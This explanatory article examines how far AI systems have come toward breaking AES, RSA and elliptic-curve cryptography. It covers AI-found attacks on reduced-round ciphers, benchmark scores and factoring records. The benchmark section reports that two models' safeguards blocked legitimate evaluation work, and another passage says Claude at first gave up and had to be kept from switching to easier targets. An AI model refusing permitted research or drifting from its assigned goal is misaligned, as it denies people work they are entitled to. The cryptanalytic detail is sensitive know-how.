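No one has proved that finding an AES key or factoring a 2,048-bit number must take a long time. Complexity theory does limit what programs can do, including AI systems. But the common argument that AI therefore can't break encryption treats the difficulty of these problems as proven, when it is only conjectured.

Complexity theorists find it puzzling that encryption remains secure. The blog post *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025) points out that computers now do well on many problems that once seemed hopeless, including large SAT instances. It suggests that machine learning works by finding a compressed description of some structure, and that it fails on ciphertext because ciphertext looks completely random, with nothing to compress. The post presents this as the beginning of a theory and calls the question "still a big mystery".

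The main concern is that a language model might discover an algorithm that ordinary computers then run. In October 2026, two models apparently discovered one that most experts had thought impossible. One reader commented that there was no need to ask whether language models could break ciphers, because they couldn't multiply two 20-digit numbers without tools. That would be a good argument if the model had to decrypt messages without tools, but a computer running the algorithm would do the arithmetic.

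### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found methods that take about 2^(0.39n) steps and hoped to lower the 0.39 further. The hypothesis held that there is some constant ε above zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in only 2^(εn) steps. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and many researchers used it to show that other problems have no fast algorithms. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it.

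OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed a few hours later. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI gives the same date for its own model's proof, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. Both algorithms count all the solutions of a formula, which also answers whether it has any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

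2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any ε, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O notation were 1, the exponent would be n for 2^16 variables, 0.75n for 2^64 and 0.5n for 2^256. It would not fall below the older methods' 0.39n until about 2^550 variables.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where this formula comes from. Anthropic's method turns the 3-SAT formula into a network of K nodes in which a string of bits links every pair of nodes. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of bits on its links. Multiplying the matching table entries for each setting of all the bits, then adding up the products, gives the number of solutions. Computing this sum directly takes 2^S steps for S bits.

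The algorithm saves time by rewriting the sum as several simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, and evaluating each in whatever order requires the least computation. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level squares the number of nodes the method can handle and, in the version Majdoddin mainly uses, divides the exponent per bit by √2. Because of the squaring, K nodes allow only about log log K levels. Dividing by √2 that many times reduces the exponent by a factor of √log K, which produces the square root in the formula. The log log n on top comes from a preliminary step that splits formulas with too many conditions into sparser ones.

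### The state of the proof

Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, OpenAI's formal theorem is about counting solutions exactly, for formulas with any fixed limit on the number of variables per condition. Its time bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but Root.cz notes that this is still enough to refute the hypothesis. People have to check that the formal definitions of 3-SAT and running time match what researchers normally mean by those terms, because Lean can't.

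Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review. They cautioned that their involvement did not certify the result and asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which Enter.co says the company agreed to publish. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated, having publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to disprove it, because a human could have explained the thinking behind the proof. The review was still under way on 7 November, when ShiftDelete.Net published *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), and the three do not appear to have announced a verdict by early December.

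Brunner and colleagues, who work mainly at MIT, already state without qualification that the hypothesis is false. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses the result to get a faster algorithm for sorting a network into separate, fully connected groups by changing at most k links. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis. A mistake is unlikely because there are two separate proofs, both checked in Lean. Majdoddin's analysis also indicates that OpenAI's algorithm works differently enough from Anthropic's that a flaw in one need not affect the other.

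### Why no cipher is weaker

Majdoddin's estimates give little support to GeekWeek's warning that the discovery could eventually threaten the encryption in common use. He estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, even after his own improvements, starts to beat older methods on general 3-SAT formulas only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Writing that number in binary would take a gigabyte, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. He estimates that OpenAI's algorithm would need even more variables to beat older methods. His paper is a preprint that he wrote with Claude models, and he estimated the figure from the main term of the running time, but it could be wrong by an enormous factor without making the algorithm usable. He also argues that no algorithm built in the same general way could beat older methods below about 2^6000 variables.

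The method has another disadvantage against AES because its running time depends on the number of variables in the formula, about 33,000 for AES-128, rather than on the 128 bits of the key. To beat brute force, a SAT algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from 33,000 to below 128, or 0.4% of the number of variables. The new running-time formula gives no reduction at this size, even with a hidden constant of 1.

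The same kind of overhead protects some problems even in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* considers problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network of n points. The natural way to express such a problem as a SAT formula takes on the order of n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving of roughly √log n.

This result doesn't weaken RSA, because mathematicians had factoring methods much faster than exponential long before 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a stronger assumption than cryptography needs. An algorithm even slightly faster than exponential in the limit would be enough to refute it, whereas one-way functions require only that typical instances take more than polynomial time. The new running time is still far greater than polynomial, so Minicrypt and Cryptomania remain as plausible as before. But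 the result does weaken the argument that a problem is hard because people have failed for decades to find a fast algorithm, at least for conjectures as precise as this one.

Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't violate this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^c for every c below 1. Most results that relied on the stronger hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, if translating 3-SAT into another problem squares the size of the input, the stronger hypothesis ruled out algorithms much faster than 2^√n for that problem, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out 2^(n^0.49). However, it can't distinguish between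 exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor. Brunner and colleagues also list even weaker conjectures to use if this one fails.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions in a footnote that there are now "slightly subexponential-time" classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation. These are separate from the quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Previous classical attacks on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA take exponential time, so the new ones are faster once keys are large enough. CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would need at real key sizes. If they run the 3-SAT algorithm as a component, they presumably have the same overhead and would be useless against any key that a computer could store.

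## How close has AI come to breaking AES and similar ciphers?

No AI system has found a usable attack on AES. The best published result, from July 2026, speeds up an attack on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds, but the attacker would still need far more data than anyone could collect. AI has made larger gains against shortened versions of less-studied ciphers, including an attack that recovers keys on a desktop computer in under an hour.

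*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using AI against a cipher. One is to train a neural network on samples of plaintext and ciphertext and hope that it learns a pattern. The other is to give a language model the cipher's design and have it look for an attack, as a human cryptanalyst would. Nearly all the recent progress has come from language models.

### Looking for patterns in ciphertext

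A neural network can learn only patterns present in its data, and cipher designers try to leave none. Each AES round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, and most rounds then mix the bytes. After two full rounds, every byte of the block depends on every byte of the input. After ten rounds, changing one bit of the plaintext flips about half of the 128 output bits, and nobody can predict which ones without the key.

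If any pattern remained, it would be a very slight bias. Detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so detecting a bias of one part in 2^40 would take about 2^80 ciphertexts. A better network can't reduce that number, because the limit comes from the data.

Older ciphers leave patterns. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which language models solved 77% of simple ciphers such as Caesar's. The 2025 paper puts AES and RSA in its hardest category.

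Modern ciphers also leave patterns if they have too few rounds. In 2019 Aron Gohr, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trained neural networks on Speck32/64, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency with a 32-bit block, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. He used differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and studies the resulting ciphertexts. The networks, which he called neural distinguishers, had to tell ciphertext pairs produced by Speck with fewer rounds from random pairs. He trained them on ten million pairs, half of each kind.

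The network was right 93% of the time for five rounds, 79% for six, 62% for seven and 51% for eight, where guessing would score 50%. At seven rounds, the best conventional test scored 59%. That test used a complete table of how often each ciphertext difference occurs, so the network was using information that the differences alone don't contain. In 2021 Benamira and colleagues showed that the network was mostly inferring what the differences had been a round or two before the end, and they built a conventional test that did nearly as well.

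Gohr used his networks to recover keys from 11-round Speck with about 2^38 operations, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack. But the networks' accuracy falls quickly as rounds are added, and conventional methods now reach further. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known attack on Speck32/64 as a conventional one that covers 14 of the 22 rounds and takes about 2^61 operations.

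### Can failed keys point to the right one?

*AI-Accelerated Brute Force Cryptanalysis*, a paper from May 2026, claims that an AI system can learn about the right key from the keys that fail. This would work if a nearly right key gave a nearly right result.

A program can break a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, by gradually improving a guess at the key. There are about 2^88 possible keys, yet a home computer can usually solve a paragraph of text in seconds. The program starts with a random key and swaps two letters. If the decrypted text looks more like English, it keeps the swap; otherwise it undoes the swap and tries another. A key with 20 of the 26 letters right gives mostly readable text, so the program can measure its progress.

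An AES key with 127 of its 128 bits right gives output that looks as wrong as any other wrong key's, so an attacker who tries a wrong key learns only that it is wrong. After 2^100 failures, the attacker has ruled out one in every 268 million possible keys and has no reason to prefer any of the rest.

In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, two Anthropic researchers, Nasr and Carlini, took 256 related messages encrypted with seven-round AES and tried all 4.3 billion values for four bytes of the last round's key. For each guess, they partly decrypted the messages and condensed the result into a 12-byte fingerprint. Only the right guess gave the right fingerprint. Another 1,020 guesses had three of the four bytes right, but each of their fingerprints was wrong in at least 11 of the 12 bytes. The wrong guesses as a whole matched the right fingerprint no more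 closely than random bytes would.

Wrong keys can give clues to the right one when a cipher has too few rounds, and Gohr's attack on Speck relied on this. When his program undid the last round with a wrong key, the network's score depended on how that key differed from the right one, and the program used the scores to choose which keys to try next. If full AES gave similar clues, anyone could demonstrate it by hiding a key from a program and counting how many trials it needed to find the key, but nobody is known to have done so.

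### A faster attack on seven-round AES

A language model can work as a researcher by reading a cipher's public design, proposing an attack and testing parts of it with ordinary programs. It doesn't need patterns in ciphertext to do this. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in this way, one against HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one against seven-round AES-128.

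The AES attack improves on a line of work that began in 2008. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which works forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext and checks whether the two agree. It treats four of the seven rounds as a core, with one round before it and two after, and has four stages:

1. The attacker prepares a table of how the core can behave. If 256 inputs differ in only one byte, which takes every possible value, then one byte of the core's output gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 such sequences, but the core can produce only a tiny fraction of them.
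2. The attacker gets the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen plaintexts. About 2^72 pairs of the resulting ciphertexts differ in a suitable way, and on average one of those pairs behaved inside the cipher as the table requires.
3. For each pair, the attacker guesses some key bytes in the outer rounds and uses them to work out the core's output sequence.
4. If that sequence is in the table, the guess is probably right, and the attacker can then find the rest of the key at little extra cost.

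In the 2008 version, the table had 2^200 entries, far more than the number of AES-128 keys. By 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean had cut it to 2^88. Their attack needed 2^24 key guesses for each pair, or 2^96 trials in all. Each trial took about as much work as eight encryptions, so the whole attack took the work of about 2^99 encryptions.

An attacker can make fewer guesses by comparing fingerprints that don't depend on a particular key byte. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one of the key bytes only changed the order of the sequence. They recorded how often each value occurred instead of the order, so they didn't have to guess that byte. Claude found a way to avoid guessing another byte, which was harder because that byte lies on the far side of an S-box.

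### Removing the key byte

The AES S-box has a simple algebraic structure. It takes the reciprocal of a byte in a number system with 256 elements, where addition is XOR, so any number added to itself gives zero. It then applies a fixed linear map L and adds a constant.

Let a be the core's output byte for a reference plaintext, and a + d the byte for another plaintext. The table supplies the differences d. From the ciphertexts, the attacker can work out S(a) + κ and S(a + d) + κ, where S is the S-box and κ is the unknown key byte. Adding the two cancels both κ and the constant. Undoing L then leaves 1/a + 1/(a + d), which equals d/(a(a + d)). Its reciprocal, g, is

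g = a²/d + a.

The key byte no longer appears. The attacker still doesn't know a, but a is the same in all 255 comparisons with the reference plaintext. The values of g are therefore the values of 1/d, all multiplied by the same unknown number and shifted by a second one.

Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Readings of 10, 20 and 40°C are 50, 68 and 104°F. On both scales, the second gap is twice the first, so someone could match the two sets of readings without knowing how to convert them. Claude used this principle to build a fingerprint and called the relation a Möbius bridge, after a type of function in geometry. The table and the ciphertexts list their values in different orders, so the fingerprint combines all the values in a way that doesn't depend on order. A later version converts each set to a standard scale and zero point before comparing them.

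The bridge cuts the number of trials by a factor of 256, from 2^96 to 2^88. But computing the fingerprint naively takes about 2^19 table lookups per trial, compared with 1,280 in the 2013 attack, which would make the new attack slightly slower overall. Claude found shortcuts that reduced this to 1,690 lookups, for a total of 2^91.4 operations, and then to 388, for a total of 2^89.3. The attack is therefore between 200 and 800 times faster than its predecessor. Nasr and Carlini suggest the figure of 200 for readers who distrust the more detailed operation count.

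### Why the attack is impractical

At the pace of the Bitcoin network, 2^99 operations would take about 20 years, and the new attack would take between nine and 38 days. But the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks under a single key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent walkthrough of the result, estimates that sending that many blocks at a terabyte per second would take 20 trillion years. The table would also fill about 16 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. Even then, the attack would succeed only about 63% of the time.

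Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the attack's overall complexity has not improved, because the data requirement hasn't changed. They also describe a version that balances data, time and memory, lowering the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

Real AES-128 has three more rounds, and the method doesn't extend to them. In the seven-round attack, the attacker needs four bytes of the last round's key to work back towards the core. With one more round at the end, the basic method would need all 16 bytes of the new last round's key, which means 2^128 guesses, as many as brute force. The bridge can't remove these extra guesses because it only works for a byte separated from the core's output by just an S-box, and every other unknown byte also passes through a step that mixes four bytes.

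Adding a single round can make AES much harder to break. Fluri and colleagues put the best earlier attacks at roughly 2^40 operations for six rounds and 2^100 for seven. The best known attack on all ten rounds is still the biclique method of 2011, which is only slightly faster than brute force.

### How Claude found the attack

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's early runs produced nothing and ended with messages that AES was too well studied for any easy improvement. A researcher replied that the models tended not to try because they assumed the problem was impossible, and that they needed "a good amount of prompting". Claude then rewrote its own agents' instructions to have them look for new ideas, and found some for attacking six-round AES.

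The researcher next suggested trying seven rounds. Over three days Claude generated several hundred million tokens and received only three substantive prompts. Two were instructions to look for new and difficult attacks rather than easy ones, and the third was an instruction not to switch to another cipher. Claude then found the Möbius bridge and refined the attack over a few more days. The project used about a billion output tokens and cost roughly $100,000.

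Anthropic (2026) also published a rewritten record of Claude's reasoning. According to that record, Claude's brief was to find a new family of attacks on six-round AES, comparable in importance to differential cryptanalysis. Claude found something much more modest, a clever addition to an existing family.

Claude produced the mathematics, but people chose the problem, built the software that kept Claude working and prevented it from moving to easier targets. Nasr and Carlini describe the discovery as fully autonomous, although Claude would have stopped at the first attempt without those people's persistence.

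### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Claude took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. They are not cryptography specialists and had to learn much of the subject as they went. The attack takes at least 2^89 operations, too many to run in full, so they had to test it in pieces. An attack that recovers keys in an hour is easy to check, because anyone can run it on a key they have chosen.

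The first test was a complete attack on a miniature version of AES with seven rounds and a 24-bit key. Building the table took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. The attack recovered all eight test keys with 64 times fewer lookups than the older method, as the theory predicts for a cipher of that size.

They also tested it on full-size seven-round AES-128, but with two shortcuts. They used their knowledge of the key to find a suitable plaintext, which an attacker could find only by collecting 2^105 blocks. They also built only the table entry that should match and some decoys, instead of all 2^88 entries. The attack recovered the key in all 50 trials, with no false matches in 1.7 million lookups.

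With the full table, the attacker could still waste too much time checking wrong guesses that match an entry. Nasr and Carlini proved a limit on how often these false matches can happen and checked the proof with Lean. The proof assumes that wrong guesses give random sequences. Their test of 4.3 billion guesses supports that assumption but does not prove it.

These tests make a basic mathematical error unlikely, but the size of the speedup is less certain. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that it was unclear how real the improvement was, since nobody could run the attack. Nasr and Carlini timed the main calculations for both the old and new methods, but their operation count leaves out the time spent looking up entries in the enormous table. Those lookups could easily take longer than the calculations they counted. Both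 attacks have this problem, though the new one uses fewer lookups.

Anthropic released the work as a technical report. Outside cryptographers commented on a draft, but the report had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

Green expects checking to remain the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right. Saarinen predicts that conferences will start to require machine-checkable proofs for papers whose main contribution is a proof. He also has models from different companies check each other's work, since their training differs.

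### Attacks that run on LEA and Serpent

Claude's results on two other ciphers are easier to verify. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts, about 17 gigabytes, and takes less than an hour on a modern desktop computer.

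Serpent was a finalist in the competition that selected AES. Mythos Preview found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. Published attacks on six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 plaintexts, 2^99 operations | 2^105 plaintexts, 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 operations |
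| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs, 2^86 operations | Under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical to run |

Both results were preliminary in July. For LEA, Anthropic was still working out how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover and whether the attack extends to 14 rounds. Neither attack affects the full version of its cipher. But the LEA attack reduced an impossible computation to one that takes an hour, a much larger improvement than the AES attack made.

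Mythos Preview also improved attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. Each improvement was less than a factor of ten, which reduces security by at most about three bits.

Some attacks on shortened AES don't involve secret keys. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, a November 2026 preprint, claims the first practical collision for a hash function built from six-round AES-128, and a seven-round collision that takes seconds if the attacker can choose the hash function's starting value. Even if both claims are correct, the collisions don't help anyone read encrypted messages, because this kind of hashing has no secret key to recover.

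### Measuring models on many ciphers

Individual successes don't show how often models fail, so Fluri and colleagues built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks based on real cryptographic designs. Most of the tasks come from schemes that NIST considered in its competitions but did not adopt. Three of the eight authors, including Nasr and Carlini, work at Anthropic.

In each task, the model gets the source code of a scheme and must write a program that attacks it. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The testers then run the attack against new keys. If the task is to tell two cases apart, guessing would be right half the time, so the attack must succeed in at least 17 of 20 trials.

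The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical breaks. The second has 142 for which the testers found no practical attack, or only a very slow one. Models attack these at full strength and, in most cases, in easy, medium and hard versions with fewer rounds or smaller keys. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of two attempts, with two hours per attempt, except in the last column.

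| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known breaks | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| Easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

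In the two-hour runs, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of those breaks exploited flaws in the designs themselves. Those two were against KINDI, a post-quantum scheme, and SpoC, a lightweight cipher. Of the rest, ten relied on programming errors in the reference code and two on gaps in the specification.

Two models independently found the same attack on SpoC, which recovers the whole 128-bit key with two queries. If the message and its accompanying unencrypted data are both empty, the cipher skips an initial scrambling step. Comparing an empty message with a one-block message then reveals the cipher's internal state. Since the scrambling is reversible, the attacker can work back to the key. Fluri and colleagues found no earlier report of this flaw.

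Memory of published attacks may explain some of the first-tier scores. To test for this, the benchmark includes AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. An efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. The attack can recover a secret if someone has reused it with as few as 11 different public values. Some models worked out a simpler attack that succeeded with 25 values, but none succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method.

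Models often identified the right weakness in the tasks they failed but ran out of time before they had a working program. This is why Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 known breaks in 16 hours but only 42 in two hours. Among older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved nine, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 solved none. The testers could not evaluate GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work.

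The benchmark includes AES with four, five and six rounds, and models broke at least one of these versions with textbook methods. A separate set of seven harder challenges includes seven-round AES. The benchmark accepts only attacks that run, so even the Möbius bridge would score zero. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) called the results early but worth watching.

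AICrypto, a benchmark from 2025, tests more general skills with 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 puzzles in which the model must exploit a deliberate weakness, and 18 proofs. The best of the 17 models tested matched or beat human experts at recalling concepts, exploiting common weaknesses and writing routine proofs, but struggled with more abstract mathematics and reasoning over many steps. Those results are too old to show what current models can do. They are also weaker evidence about real ciphers than results from CryptanalysisBench, whose designers did not plant the weaknesses in its schemes.

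### How much the results matter

Anthropic concluded that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. Green was impressed by how much the model had done with so little guidance, but he considered the AES attack a small step beyond the 2013 work. He said the models can understand, combine and extend existing attacks, but he saw no sign yet of the groundbreaking intuition that real progress against symmetric ciphers would require.

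Green is confident in these ciphers mainly because their designers make them messy on purpose. A symmetric cipher only has to be quick to compute and hard to untangle, so designers can keep adding rounds of scrambling until no useful structure is left. He doubts that many more hours of intelligent effort alone will change this. If AI finds stronger attacks, he hopes it will also help design stronger ciphers.

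Anthropic is more concerned about the many ciphers that have received less scrutiny than they deserve, some of which may have weaknesses nobody has noticed. Its own results support this. After a billion tokens of work on AES, the most studied cipher, Claude had an attack that was still unusable. It found attacks that can be run against LEA and SpoC, which fewer people had studied. A device that uses an obscure cipher is therefore at greater risk from AI than one that uses AES.

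Green expects AI to make more progress on public-key cryptography. Its designers can't simply add more scrambling, because each method needs a mathematical structure that lets the holder of the private key reverse the calculation.

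## Are RSA and elliptic curves safe from AI?

Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system can break RSA at the key sizes in use. The largest RSA challenge number factored so far has 896 bits, and Claude helped factor it. Factoring a 2,048-bit number by the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work. The safety of elliptic curves is more in doubt. On 2 December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and the reaction suggests the discoveries concern 256-bit curves. A large enough quantum computer would break both systems.

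### How factoring reveals the key

To make an RSA key, the owner picks two secret primes, such as 3 and 11, and publishes their product, N = 33, along with a second number, e = 3. Anyone can encrypt a number m below 33 by computing m^e and keeping the remainder after dividing by N. For example, 4^3 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, so the message 4 is encrypted as 31.

The owner decrypts with a private exponent, d. To calculate it, the owner subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20, then finds a d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Here d is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Raising 31 to the seventh power gives 27,512,614,111, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

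An eavesdropper knows 33 and 3. Once they factor 33 into 3 and 11, they can find d the same way the owner did. In a 2,048-bit key, N has 617 digits, but a computer that has the primes can still find d in a fraction of a second. Someone who factors N can therefore read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature.

An elliptic-curve key uses points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime, here 17. A rule for "adding" two points always gives another point on the curve. The owner picks a secret number d, the private key, then adds up d copies of a fixed public point and publishes the result. With the starting point (5, 1), two copies give (6, 3), three give (10, 6) and four give (3, 1), so an owner whose private key is 4 publishes (3, 1). An attacker could list every point on this curve in a minute. The widely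 used curve P-256 has about 2^256 points, and the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps.

### Faster ways to factor

Factoring programs can factor an RSA number without trying every possible divisor, so the difficulty of an exhaustive search isn't a useful measure of RSA's security. The smaller prime in a 2,048-bit RSA number can be almost as large as 2^1024. If attackers had to try every divisor, RSA would be far stronger than AES-256, and no computer could finish the search.

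They look instead for two different squares that leave the same remainder after division by N. If N is 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Their difference, (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), must therefore be a multiple of 1,649. The first bracket is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649. Dividing 1,649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97.

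To factor a large number, a program collects billions of remainders that split entirely into small primes. It then uses linear algebra to pick a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times, which makes the product a square. The number field sieve, which grew out of a 1988 proposal by John Pollard, does part of the work in a second number system. This makes the numbers it has to split smaller, and therefore more likely to split entirely into small primes.

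Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL give the sieve's running time as

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The table compares it with earlier methods, ignoring lower-order terms.

| Method | Steps to factor N | At 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | √N | 2^1024 |
| Pollard's rho method (1975) | N^(1/4) | 2^512 |
| Quadratic sieve (1981) | exp(√(ln N ln ln N)) | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve (about 1990) | exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)) | 2^117 |

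Forecasters have underestimated these improvements before. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 a team factored that number in eight months, using the quadratic sieve on about 1,600 computers. Faster hardware explains only a small part of the difference.

Stamm-Wilbrandt timed how long one desktop processor took to factor smaller challenge numbers. A 100-digit number took an hour and a half, and a 110-digit number took nearly 14 hours, about nine times as long. With trial division, ten extra digits would have multiplied the time by 100,000.

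The formula is more reliable for comparing two similar sizes than for counting operations. It predicts that factoring an 829-bit number takes 2.7 times as much work as factoring a 795-bit one. The team that factored both needed three times as much computing time for the larger number. The smaller took 900 core-years in 2019, according to the announcement on SoylentNews, and the larger took 2,700 in 2020, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

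### Two records in September 2026

The 829-bit record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260. He joked that he had used pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* first reported that he had apparently done it without AI. His technical account came out six days later. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* explains that he used the number field sieve and existing open-source software, but moved the most demanding computations to graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's AI coding agents helped him write and optimise the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the runs.

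The computation produced 8.3 billion distinct relations (the useful remainders) and then solved a matrix with 656 million rows. It took two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth around $414,000. Lu estimated that his sieving step was about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method. He stressed that he had found no new mathematical attack.

Later that month Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit challenge number with Claude's help. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that Weis used up to 2,048 high-end GPUs and said the work did not affect 2,048-bit keys. Factoring an 896-bit number should take 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit number, according to the formula. That would be about 12,700 GPU-days at Lu's efficiency, or six days if all 2,048 GPUs ran throughout. Such a result needs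 a good implementation and a lot of hardware, but no new factoring method.

Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. If the smaller number took ten days, the larger would take roughly a billion years on the same machines. Scaling up Lu's costs gives a bill of about $4 × 10^16, some 300 times the world's yearly economic output. An independent comparison gives a similar answer. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at a 74-bit security level, and the usual figure for 2,048 bits is 112. That 38-bit difference means 2.7 × 10^11 times as much work, three times what the formula gives for those two sizes. Even if the formula overstated the work a thousandfold, the 2,048-bit number would still take about a million years on the same machines.

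Breaking an old 1,024-bit RSA key would take about 78 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, or roughly $32 million at Lu's prices. A government could afford that, though the matrix step is harder to spread over many machines than the sieving.

Better engineering alone won't make 2,048-bit keys practical to break, since another tenfold saving would only reduce a billion years to 100 million. A new algorithm could do it. If an AI system found a way to lower the constant 1.923 in the formula to 1.5, a 2,048-bit number would take only about 640 times the work that the 896-bit number takes today, or eight million GPU-days. A company with 200,000 GPUs could finish in six weeks if the work divided evenly. No one has published such a method, but no theorem rules it out.

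### Forging signatures without factoring

An attacker can sometimes forge RSA signatures without factoring N. In October 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published a way to do this using a 2007 variant of the number field sieve. The attacker first needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number it receives, without adding padding, the fixed data that normal signatures include. After enough queries and a long computation, the attacker can forge signatures offline.

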